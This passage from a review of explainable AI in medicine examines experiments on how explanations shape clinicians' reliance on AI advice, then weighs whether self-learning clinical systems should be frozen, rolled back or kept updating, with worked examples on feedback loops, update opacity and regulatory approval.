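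Blackman and Veerapen answer that a court should ask whether the doctor's decision was reasonable at the time, since good decisions can have bad outcomes. They compare a black box to a clinical guideline, which doctors consult without being bound by it, and point out that about half of all guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The comparison is useful for liability, but it doesn't support their suggestion that guidelines are black boxes, because the experts can write down their reasons and other doctors can dispute them.

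If the software was at fault, a heat map would probably be poor evidence. One author in the review expects that court experts would need the model's parameters, its training and validation records and the results of clinical tests, and might have to retest the system themselves. Babic and colleagues add that modern systems often combine several models. An investigator who had only a separate, approximate explanation for each model could end up further from the source of the mistake.

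## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Babic and colleagues expect explanations to make doctors overconfident, while Hatherley and colleagues expect them to improve accuracy. Researchers who gave clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation have found both effects, sometimes in the same experiment.

The main danger is automation bias, which can be strong even among specialists. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. When the advice was right, the least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly, and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%. Explanations would be very valuable if they helped doctors notice such errors.

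### What an experiment has to measure

To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment has to compare doctors who see advice and an explanation with doctors who see only the advice. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* describes a test of MyRiskSurgery, software that predicts complications after operations and displays the three inputs that contributed most. Physicians sorted patients into risk groups better after using it, with net improvements of 12% and 16% for two complications, but the predictions alone might have produced these improvements.

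The experiment also has to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose the X-ray classifier advises doctors on whether 100 patients have pneumonia, and it is right about 80 of them. With these invented figures, an explanation improves the average but makes doctors worse at catching errors:

| Correct decisions by doctors | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
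|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 patients) | 64 (80%) | 72 (90%) |
| AI wrong (20 patients) | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
| All 100 patients | 76 | 80 |

The explanation has only made the doctors agree with the AI more often, and a cue that carried no information about the patient might have had the same effect. The benefit also depends on how accurate the AI is. In a hospital where the classifier is right about only 60 patients in 100, the same doctors would make 72 correct decisions without the explanation and 70 with it. Researchers hope to see appropriate reliance, where doctors follow good advice and overrule bad advice.

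Another test is to show doctors a wrong explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a study of insulin doses, researchers shuffled the inputs and their contributions in ten cases without telling the doctors. Experts checked that the shuffled explanations weren't plausible by accident. If doctors decide equally well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the real ones probably isn't what helps them.

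### Experiments with medical images

Hatherley and colleagues defend heat maps with an experiment that has the right comparison group, people who saw the AI's score without a heat map. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays within 35 minutes. All of them saw an AI score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The researchers ran a similar experiment in a Siemens factory, where workers inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects.

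They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images with a lesion or defect and the accuracy on images without one:

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

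The heat maps improved the radiologists' accuracy by 4.7 percentage points without slowing them down. But the radiologists who saw them overruled the AI's errors slightly less often than those who saw only the score, a difference that may be due to chance. Hatherley and colleagues quote the paper's general conclusion that people with heat maps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, which was true for the factory workers but not for the radiologists.

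The radiologists' results look much like the invented table. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions, where correct answers rose from about 68% to 77%. The AI on its own missed 29% of the lesions but correctly judged 93% of the X-rays without lesions. A radiologist who simply agreed with the AI more often would have raised fewer false alarms.

Even so, the heat maps could be worth having. If radiologists kept the same habits, the maps would lead to more correct decisions as long as the AI was right more than about 42% of the time. A hospital would still have to consider which errors the radiologists stopped catching, because a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan.

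Other experiments found that most of the benefit came from the AI's prediction, not the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern among sonographers estimating fetal age from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was also not significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without.

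In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a seriously flawed model. They recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

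Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The changes from this baseline were as follows:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, and that difference was not significant. This is disappointing because the maps for those models highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease, such as bone, yet most clinicians apparently didn't take this as a reason to distrust the prediction.

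Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation in a 2024 experiment with 220 physicians, published in *Radiology*. Some physicians saw a local explanation, which marked the relevant area of the patient's chest X-ray, while others saw a global one, a typical image of the disease from earlier cases. Local explanations made correct advice more persuasive but did not help physicians recognise incorrect advice. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, point out that the explanations influenced physicians largely unconsciously.

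### Lists of inputs and interactive screens

Kraft and colleagues' own experiment had more encouraging results. They studied arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that specialists count in overnight recordings to diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Eight professional scorers marked arousals manually, with a black-box AI, and with a transparent version that showed which signals had contributed most to each suggestion. The scorers saw the AI's suggestions either from the start or only when checking their finished work.

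When scorers used the AI to check their work, the transparent version improved their median performance at identifying individual arousals by about 30% over the black box. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with few or no changes. However, the transparent version also displayed the model's confidence and the threshold for reporting an arousal, so the list of signals may not explain all of the improvement. The comparison with unaided scorers used the clinical standard on which the researchers had trained the AI, so scorers could improve just by agreeing with the AI.

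When an AI system uses laboratory values or other tabular data, researchers often measure whether doctors accept its advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians decided how much blood to order before an operation. Each made a decision, saw the system's recommendation and could then change it. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and a clinical explanation in words.

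The researchers calculated the "weight of advice", which is 0 if the doctor ignores the recommendation and 1 if she adopts it completely. Suppose she first orders two units of blood, the system recommends six, and she changes her order to five. She has moved three-quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75. Among senior doctors on the hospital faculty, the average was 0.34 with the recommendation alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation. The doctors also rated the version with the clinical explanation highest for trust and ease of use.

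This is good evidence that words persuade doctors more than a SHAP chart does. But greater acceptance benefits patients only if the recommendation is better than the doctor's first decision, and weight of advice doesn't measure that. A doctor who moved from the right amount of blood to the wrong one would score as high as one who moved the other way.

Zhu and colleagues tested their system for kidney and pregnancy care with 16 clinicians. The system gives a written summary of risk factors and shows how a patient's risk changes over time. Clinicians found the work less demanding and were more confident in their diagnoses, but their diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same. Lower effort is a benefit in a busy clinic. More confidence without more accuracy is a concern, because a confident doctor may be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

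Senior doctors examined the underlying data more actively and took slightly longer, looking for flaws in the AI's reasoning. Junior doctors interacted with the system less and mostly used it to organise their own analysis. When the AI's recommendation differed from a clinician's judgement but came with plausible evidence, the clinician often reconsidered the case and didn't necessarily lose trust in the system.

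Screen design may matter less than developers hope. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a conventional dashboard. Both explained the same heart-disease model with the same SHAP values, counterfactuals and "what if" calculations. The chat assistant's language model only chose which calculation to run. Fixed templates displayed the result, so the language model could not misreport a SHAP value.

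The five participants, who ranged from medical students to practising clinicians, had no clear favourite between the chat and the dashboard. The chat was easier to start with and only answered questions about one patient, while the dashboard showed that patient and the model's general behaviour side by side. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a combination of the two. The experiment can suggest design ideas, but it was too small to show which interface leads to better decisions.

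### Written reasons from language models

Language models can write clinical explanations that doctors find persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases that included a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw text from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a chain of thought leading to a single diagnosis.

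Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 points above the group that saw only a diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge whether the AI is right.

Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model support only part of this conclusion:

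| | Diagnosis only | Five diagnoses | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The chain of thought was much safer than the list of five suggestions, because radiologists often accepted the first suggestion on the list even when it was wrong. But they rejected wrong diagnoses no more often with the chain of thought than with the diagnosis alone. They accepted a right diagnosis at least as readily when the reasoning contained errors as when it didn't, so they probably weren't checking the steps closely.

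Part of the advantage may have come from the model's accuracy, which was 80% when it wrote a chain of thought and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was no longer significant when they kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this also removed cases where the AI's help mattered most. The language model alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

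Written explanations may be riskier for people without medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xuhai Xu and colleagues compared how 623 lay people and 153 primary-care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI advice. Explanations from a language model made the lay participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced physicians benefited in both situations, probably because they could compare the text with what they already knew about skin disease.

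This matters outside hospitals because many people now read such explanations without a doctor. Digital Health Insights cites a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which one in three people said they used AI for physical or mental health advice.

Lack and colleagues argue that a chain of thought makes a model look like a competent reasoner, so deferring to it seems sensible. The lay participants' results fit this argument, but the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a chain of thought as without one.

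### Why the results differ

The most important factor is probably whether an explanation exposes the AI's error. Senoner and colleagues gave the factory workers a reference picture of a faultless product. If the heat map highlighted a component that matched the picture exactly, the worker could see at once that the AI was wrong. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's chest without the disease. When a heat map highlights a faint shadow, she still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion.

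Sometimes an explanation contains a clue that the model is unreliable, but the clinician has to recognise it. A heat map that highlights bone is a warning sign only to someone who knows that a model can learn to recognise a patient's age instead of a disease. The participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study were hospital clinicians, not AI developers, and many may have taken the odd location for a harmless quirk.

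Experts are better at recognising bad advice, as the mammogram and dermatology experiments found, but they have less to gain from good advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, explanations that accompanied correct advice helped physicians who don't normally read X-rays much more than those who do. An explanation could therefore be most useful to the doctors who are least able to tell when it is misleading.

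The form of an explanation can matter as much as its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports experiments with medical students and the general public. Participants said they understood and trusted SHAP explanations less than those from a simple method that removes one input at a time. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for format, because people mainly preferred text to charts. Readers may therefore learn little about SHAP from a study that compares a SHAP chart with a paragraph of text.

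The AI's accuracy also affects the result. If the AI in an experiment is wrong in one case out of five, participants soon learn to be careful. A doctor using a very accurate system might see hundreds of correct outputs before the first error, and might have stopped checking by then. Most experiments last less than a day, so they can't show whether doctors still read the explanations after six months.

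### Reported trust and actual behaviour

Many evaluations only ask doctors whether they like an explanation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP "increases trust" in a model that detects irregular heartbeats. The researchers call this strong validation of their approach. But more trust is justified only if the model is reliable, and the survey didn't test whether the report helped cardiologists notice the model's mistakes.

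Explanations don't always increase reported trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, found a significant positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

Doctors' stated opinions of an AI system are also a poor guide to how they use it. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians were sceptical of advice labelled as coming from an AI but relied on it anyway. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which reported trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the system. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists found all three kinds of text about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed.

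In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked while choosing drug doses in a simulated hospital room. Some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately unsafe. The physicians looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but they did not pay noticeably more attention to the explanations beside them. Their ratings of how useful an explanation was also did not match how long they had looked at it.

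### Reducing automation bias

The best-known remedy is to make doctors commit to a judgment before they see the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three measures of this kind, which they call "cognitive forcing", with 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced ingredients with ones lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

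Online participants choosing ingredients followed wrong AI advice less often when the system didn't show them the advice and an explanation immediately. They liked these designs less, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Doctors might react differently, since they have more at stake.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the same idea on 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. In the invented table, by contrast, an explanation increased agreement with both good and bad advice. Deciding first did not take longer overall, but radiologists who did so were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

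The dermatology experiment gives a better reason to delay the AI's advice, because both lay people and physicians did worse on cases where the AI was wrong if they saw its suggestion first. Kraft and colleagues also found that scorers counted arousals more accurately when they used the AI only to check their finished work. But this took longer, and most scorers preferred help from the start.

Good advice can also be less useful when it comes late. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software that found that suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming their first hypotheses, but hardly helped afterwards. Asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's recommendation is therefore most suitable where they are already competent and the main danger is that a wrong recommendation will persuade them. For a rare disease that the doctor might not think of,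 an early suggestion could be worth that risk.

A forced wait would slow routine work considerably. In Senoner and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw only a score spent about 11 seconds on each X-ray, so a 30-second delay would almost quadruple the time per image. A hospital could limit the delay to cases where a mistake would be serious. It could also have doctors record their own answer first and show them an explanation only if the AI disagrees, which is when many say they want one.

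Hatherley and colleagues also suggest showing several recommendations instead of one, so that doctors have to think about the alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues tested a version of this, a list of five diagnoses, and it had the worst results of the three formats. They suspect that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. Developers should test this remedy before using it.

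### How often researchers test explanations

Most explanations in medical AI research are never tested this way. Mozolewski and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Ahmed Salih and colleagues of 213 studies that used explainable AI in cardiology. In 43% of the studies, the researchers did not validate the explanations. In another 37%, they only compared the explanations with the medical literature, which tests whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful or useful. Clinical experts helped validate the explanations in 11% of the studies.

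Across all fields, about 20% of evaluations of explainable AI involve users, and only about 5% involve real users doing their real work, according to Kraft and colleagues. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* looked for usable clinical systems that clinicians had evaluated and found only 17 papers that met its criteria. In the medical imaging review that describes the neurosurgeons, just eight studies (15.7%) were rated as having a low risk of bias.

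None of the experiments described here measured what happened to patients. Most used past cases or written descriptions, so the doctors' decisions affected no patients. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned doctors to see AI advice with or without an explanation and then compared their patients' deaths, complications or length of stay.

A trial could in principle test whether explaining an AI system's recommendations to doctors reduces deaths. In 2024 Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues reported a trial in Taiwan with 15,965 patients, in which some doctors received an alert when an AI system classified a patient as at high risk of dying based on an electrocardiogram. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Researchers could instead give both groups the alert and add an explanation for only one. The difference in deaths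 would probably be smaller than 0.7 percentage points, so they would need many more patients to detect it.

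## Whether to stop self-learning systems that become incomprehensible

One request that Giebel and colleagues recorded was that self-learning systems should stop evolving once they are no longer comprehensible. They don't explain what stopping would involve. For a hospital whose sepsis score keeps learning, it could mean three things:

- freezing, which ends the learning but keeps the current version in use
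- rolling back, which replaces the current version with an earlier one
- withdrawing, which switches the score off

"Stop evolving" most naturally means freezing the system, which preserves a version nobody understands if the hospital acts only after the system has become incomprehensible. Rolling it back restores a version doctors knew but loses anything useful the model has learned since. Withdrawing it removes the correct alerts along with the incomprehensible advice, so doctors would have to notice the patients who need attention without its help.

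The interviewees also wanted systems to be updated regularly with new data and guidelines, and a quality assurance representative said the algorithm must be "continuously checked and adapted". Both requests can be met only if someone can tell whether an adaptation is good or bad.

### One update under three regimes

Suppose the hospital buys a laboratory machine that reports every lactate value 0.5 too high. In the two-input sepsis formula, a patient with a heart rate of 100 and a lactate of 3.0 has a risk of 25%, below the alert threshold of 30%. The new machine reports 3.5, so the same patient scores 38% and sets off an alert.

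A locked score's formula does not change, so the false alarms continue until someone looks for the cause. The hospital can then have the machine adjusted, or the manufacturer can release a corrected score.

If the manufacturer retrains the score at intervals, it collects recent records, including which patients turned out to have sepsis, and trains a candidate version on them. With enough data, training would lower the formula's starting value from −8.7 to −9.3, which would cancel the error (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6). The manufacturer compares both versions on patients whose records it kept out of the training. The hospital can also run the candidate in the background without showing doctors its scores. A developer told Giebel and colleagues that this background testing lasts around six months before a system's first introduction. If the candidate passes, it goes into use on a known date, and the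 manufacturer keeps the old version as a fallback.

A continuously learning score adapts sooner. Every confirmed or excluded case of sepsis changes its parameters slightly, and the false alarms might fade within weeks. But nobody has tested the version currently in use, which has adapted to a faulty machine. If a technician then corrects the machine, a patient with a heart rate of 100 and a lactate of 3.3 should score 32% and set off an alert, but the adapted formula gives 21%. The score will miss such patients until it relearns its old formula.

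How often a model learns is separate from how closely people monitor it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes "conventional" updating, in which hardly anyone monitors the model between updates and its users may be the first to report a problem. In "dynamic" updating, monitoring is continuous, but developers still release each update as a separate step. Dynamic updating would have revealed the rise in alerts within days without letting the score change itself.

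Continuous learning also brings risks that locked models don't have. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, list "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old. For example, a sepsis score updated on flu patients all winter might get worse at recognising post-surgical infections. They also warn about data poisoning, because an attacker who feeds false data to a learning model can affect every later patient, rather than one output at a time as with a locked model.

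Hatherley and Sparrow worry mainly that copies of the same system will come to behave differently. If two hospitals start with the same sepsis score and each copy learns from its own patients, the same patient values may eventually give a risk of 25% in one hospital and 40% in the other. A doctor who works in both would have to learn two systems with the same name, and a regulator might have to monitor every copy. A rule about stopping such systems would also have to apply to each copy separately.

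Manufacturers can prevent this with federated learning, in which the hospitals train one shared model without pooling their records, but the shared model may fit each hospital less well. Among Giebel and colleagues' interviewees, those with a technical background wanted systems adapted to each hospital, while the physician representative wanted one standard.

### When a model learns from its own effects

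A successful alert changes the data from which the next version learns. Suppose 1,000 patients have all three findings in the earlier example and a risk of 46%, so that 460 of them will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes. The alert prompts doctors to give antibiotics early, which prevents half of these cases. The manufacturer retrains the score on each period's patients:

| Version | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients who develop sepsis | Risk the next version learns |
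|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | Yes | 230 | 23% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 460 | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | Yes | 230 | 23% |

Every version describes its training data correctly, but Version 2 stops the alerts because they worked, and 230 more patients develop sepsis. The asthma rule arose in the same way, except that the doctors decided on intensive care themselves.

A continuously learning score would alternate less neatly. Its prediction would slide from 46% toward 30% until some alerts stopped. More patients would then fall ill, and the prediction would rise again. It would probably hover around the threshold, alerting doctors to some of these patients but not others.

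In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such loops with records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in two US hospitals. They assumed that doctors acted on a model's predictions of death and that this saved some patients. When they retrained the model once on the resulting data, its specificity fell by 9% to 39%, so it raised many more false alarms at the same sensitivity. The size of the drop depended on how often the simulated doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked.

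The manufacturer can weaken the loop by keeping older records in the training data. If half the records predated the alerts, version 2 would predict about 35% and still trigger the alert. Better still, the manufacturer can record who received early antibiotics and estimate what would have happened without them. Estimating this is difficult because doctors don't choose at random whom to treat. A hospital could find out by withholding the alert from a random sample of patients, but an ethics committee might well refuse.

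A locked score doesn't learn from its own effects, but those effects can still mislead the people who check it. An audit would find a predicted risk of 46% and an actual rate of 23%, and someone might mistake the score's effect for an error and "correct" the score.

The experts' proposal would not prevent any of this. The loop can occur in the two-input formula, where it would shrink the weight on lactate and produce a new formula that everyone could read but that would still be dangerous.

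### Measures of lost comprehensibility

A deep neural network is opaque even before its first update. If "no longer comprehensible" means that people can't follow the calculation, a rule to stop such systems would ban black boxes from the start. If it means that people understand the system less well than before, the hospital needs a way to measure understanding before and after each update.

Hatherley calls the second problem *update opacity*. It occurs when experts can't tell why the current version of a system gives a different output from an earlier version for the same inputs. If one patient scores 72% in March and another with identical findings scores 55% in October, their doctor has to decide which version to trust. The newer version isn't necessarily better, because adding training data sometimes makes a model less accurate.

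Hatherley argues that post hoc explanations can't help with this because they describe only the current version. That is true of the explanations on most screens, but a hospital that has kept the March version can run both versions on the October patient and compare the two lists of decisive parameters. Hatherley also discusses such "bi-factual" explanations and expects them to share the weaknesses of other approximations.

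There are at least three ways to put a number on lost comprehensibility.

**Predicting the outputs.** The hospital could show doctors 20 patient records and ask whether the score would trigger an alert for each. If they are right about 17 before an update and 12 afterwards, they understand its behaviour less well. This comes closest to what the experts seem to have wanted, because it tests the people who use the system. But it takes up doctors' time, and 20 records are too few to rule out chance. The result also depends on when the hospital runs the test, because doctors who have used the new version for a month may do as well as before.

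Gagan Bansal and colleagues observed a similar recovery in 2019. People who worked with an AI system learned when to trust it. An update upset those habits, so the person and the AI together made more mistakes for a while, even if the AI had improved. The participants were online workers doing an artificial task. In a hospital, mistakes during such a period could harm patients.

Bansal and colleagues proposed a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. It can be calculated without testing users. Suppose the old version of a sepsis score correctly classifies 80 of 100 patients and the new version 88. If the new version is still right for 72 of the original 80, the compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.90. The update has corrected 16 errors and introduced 8 that doctors have no experience with.

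A developer can train a system for high compatibility, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Hatherley adds that medicine has no universally agreed definition of sepsis, so it may be uncertain whether the system's answer is right. The compatibility score measures how much the system's correct behaviour has changed, which isn't quite the same as how well people understand the system.

A hospital can measure the size of a readable model by counting its terms. An additive model that has grown from 12 curves to 56 is harder to read, and the developer could set a limit in advance. A neural network usually has the same number of parameters after an update as before, so a limit on parameters would not trigger a halt. The developer could instead count how many yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to reproduce most of the network's outputs. But the tree only approximates the network, and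 its size depends on how close a match the developer demands.

**Attributions.** The hospital could compare the decisive parameters before and after an update. Suppose five inputs change places like this:

| Input | Rank before | Rank after | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Blood pressure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart rate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Temperature | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Breathing rate | 5 | 4 | 1 |

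The squared differences add up to 8, and with n inputs the rank correlation is

```
1 - 6 × 8 / (n × (n² - 1))  =  1 - 48/120  =  0.6
```

This shows that the model's apparent reasons have changed, but not whether they have become worse. The correlation is 0.6 in either case. If the new laboratory machine gives erratic lactate values, the model should rely on lactate less, but if many of the new training records lack a lactate value, the change may be a mistake.

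A value of 1 isn't reassuring either, because ranks usually ignore direction. Lactate could stay at the top of the list while switching from raising the score to lowering it. Some of the change in rank may come from the explanation method, since SHAP rankings can differ between runs on an unchanged model.

Another problem with heat maps is that different measures of how far a map has moved can give conflicting results. In Elangovan and Ting's experiment, the ResNet50V2 maps from before and after further training overlapped by just 38%, but the centre of the heat shifted by only about 14% of the image's diagonal. A hospital might therefore stop the model if it measured the overlap but let it continue if it measured the centre.

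These measures could be useful as warnings, but none of them shows that a model has become dangerous, so none is a good reason to switch it off automatically. A sudden drop in the rank correlation is easy to detect without waiting until doctors know which patients had sepsis, so it could prompt someone to compare the versions before patients come to harm.

The proposal works better for models that start out comprehensible. A developer could let the heights of an additive model's curves change but forbid new curves and new inputs. The model would then stay about as comprehensible as it was, so nobody would have to detect when it became incomprehensible.

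### Reasons to halt

The best argument for the experts' rule concerns responsibility. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. The manufacturer retrains it after a change to the hospitals' scanners. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the advice changes for some elderly patients. Four days later, a junior doctor unaware of the update keeps a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse.

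The manufacturer can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system. Neither can show that the doctor knew what the update had changed. Someone who favours stopping such systems would say that the update should not have reached her, because no one can take responsibility for the consequences of a change that can't be explained to the people who have to act on it.

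Doctors' experience with a system is also a safeguard. After eight months of use, they may have learned that a sepsis score overestimates the risk after a seizure, even if they don't know how the score works. An update can make this knowledge wrong without anyone telling them. Freezing the system prevents this, which is a reason to freeze even a black box that nobody ever understood.

Self-learning systems also raise the issue of consent. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a strong case for treating continuous learning as medical research and the patients involved as research subjects. Hatherley and Sparrow think that patients may need to know about the risks of learning systems that help to deliver treatment, such as surgical robots, but probably not about the risks of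 systems that only advise the doctor.

A short freeze also usually does little harm. Hospitals usually change slowly, so a sepsis score that stops learning for a month is unlikely to become much less accurate. Critics of the proposal tend to argue against stopping updates altogether, which is a much more drastic step.

### Reasons to keep updating

Conditions in a hospital keep changing after a model is frozen. Hatherley describes three sources of dataset shift: changes in technology, population and behaviour. New record software may store the same information in a different format, or wealthier people may move into a poor district. If a celebrity announces that she has a rare disease, many more people ask for a test, and a model that learned from the earlier, sicker group may overestimate the new group's risk.

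The damage may be hard to see. Sharon Davis and colleagues trained models to predict kidney injury using 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, then tracked the models for nine years. They reported in 2017 that the models still ranked patients about as well as before but increasingly overestimated their risk. For example, a patient with a score of 46% might still have been sicker than one with a lower score, though the true risk at that score had fallen to 30%.

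So freezing a system doesn't even keep it comprehensible. The formula stays the same, but a doctor who learned what 46% meant in the first year has the wrong idea by the ninth. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) makes the related argument that distinguishing locked from adaptive systems in regulation misses the central risks, because either kind can become unreliable when patients change, when the link between findings and disease changes, or when the model is unstable.

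Opponents of halting these systems add that an output harms patients by being wrong, not by being incomprehensible. If an update that nobody can explain reduces the number of sepsis patients a score misses from 60 to 40, stopping the update would leave 20 more patients without an alert. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a general halt because a system that never changes gradually becomes less suited to its surroundings.

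The argument for letting a self-learning system keep running because it is improving is convincing if someone has measured the improvement. The figures often arrive late, include too few patients from small groups or depend on a disputed diagnosis. The argument therefore supports updates that have passed a test much more than continuous learning, where patients receive the new version's advice before anybody knows whether it is better.

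### Changes agreed in advance

A compromise is to let a system change only in ways that the manufacturer has described and a regulator has accepted beforehand. For the sepsis score, the manufacturer's plan might allow retraining on data from new laboratory machines, provided that the new version still detects at least 80% of patients with sepsis. It might forbid adding new inputs or using the score in children. Any other change would need a new review.

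This replaces the vague question of whether people still understand the system with one that can be answered. But the plan can only cover changes that someone foresaw. For example, no manufacturer would have included a pandemic in a plan written in 2019. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus less on advance plans and more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment. They also want regulators to check that similar patients receive similar treatment.

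Repeated small changes are also a problem. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device* compares approving updates to trials that test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, standards can slip, which statisticians call bio-creep. If a plan accepts any update whose AUC is at most 0.01 below the previous version's, ten updates could all pass and still lower the AUC from 0.85 to 0.75.

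Comparing every update with the original version prevents this, but other statistical difficulties remain. According to *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms*, the usual tests can guarantee a low rate of wrong approvals only if the data stay stable over time. But manufacturers update models largely because the data change.

Ferrario and Hatherley want to add a rule for changes that are allowed but that doctors should know about. The manufacturer lists the properties that matter, measures them at launch and after each update, and adds up the differences. If the total exceeds a set threshold, it has to tell users. With invented figures and a threshold of 0.10, the sepsis score might look like this:

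| Property | At launch | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Share of sepsis cases detected, patients over 75 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Share of all patients with an alert | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.14 |

Doctors would then see a short on-screen notice with the date of the update and a warning that alerts for patients over 75 may differ from before. Auditors would get a longer record. The manufacturer would not announce every update, because doctors would soon stop reading the notices if it did.

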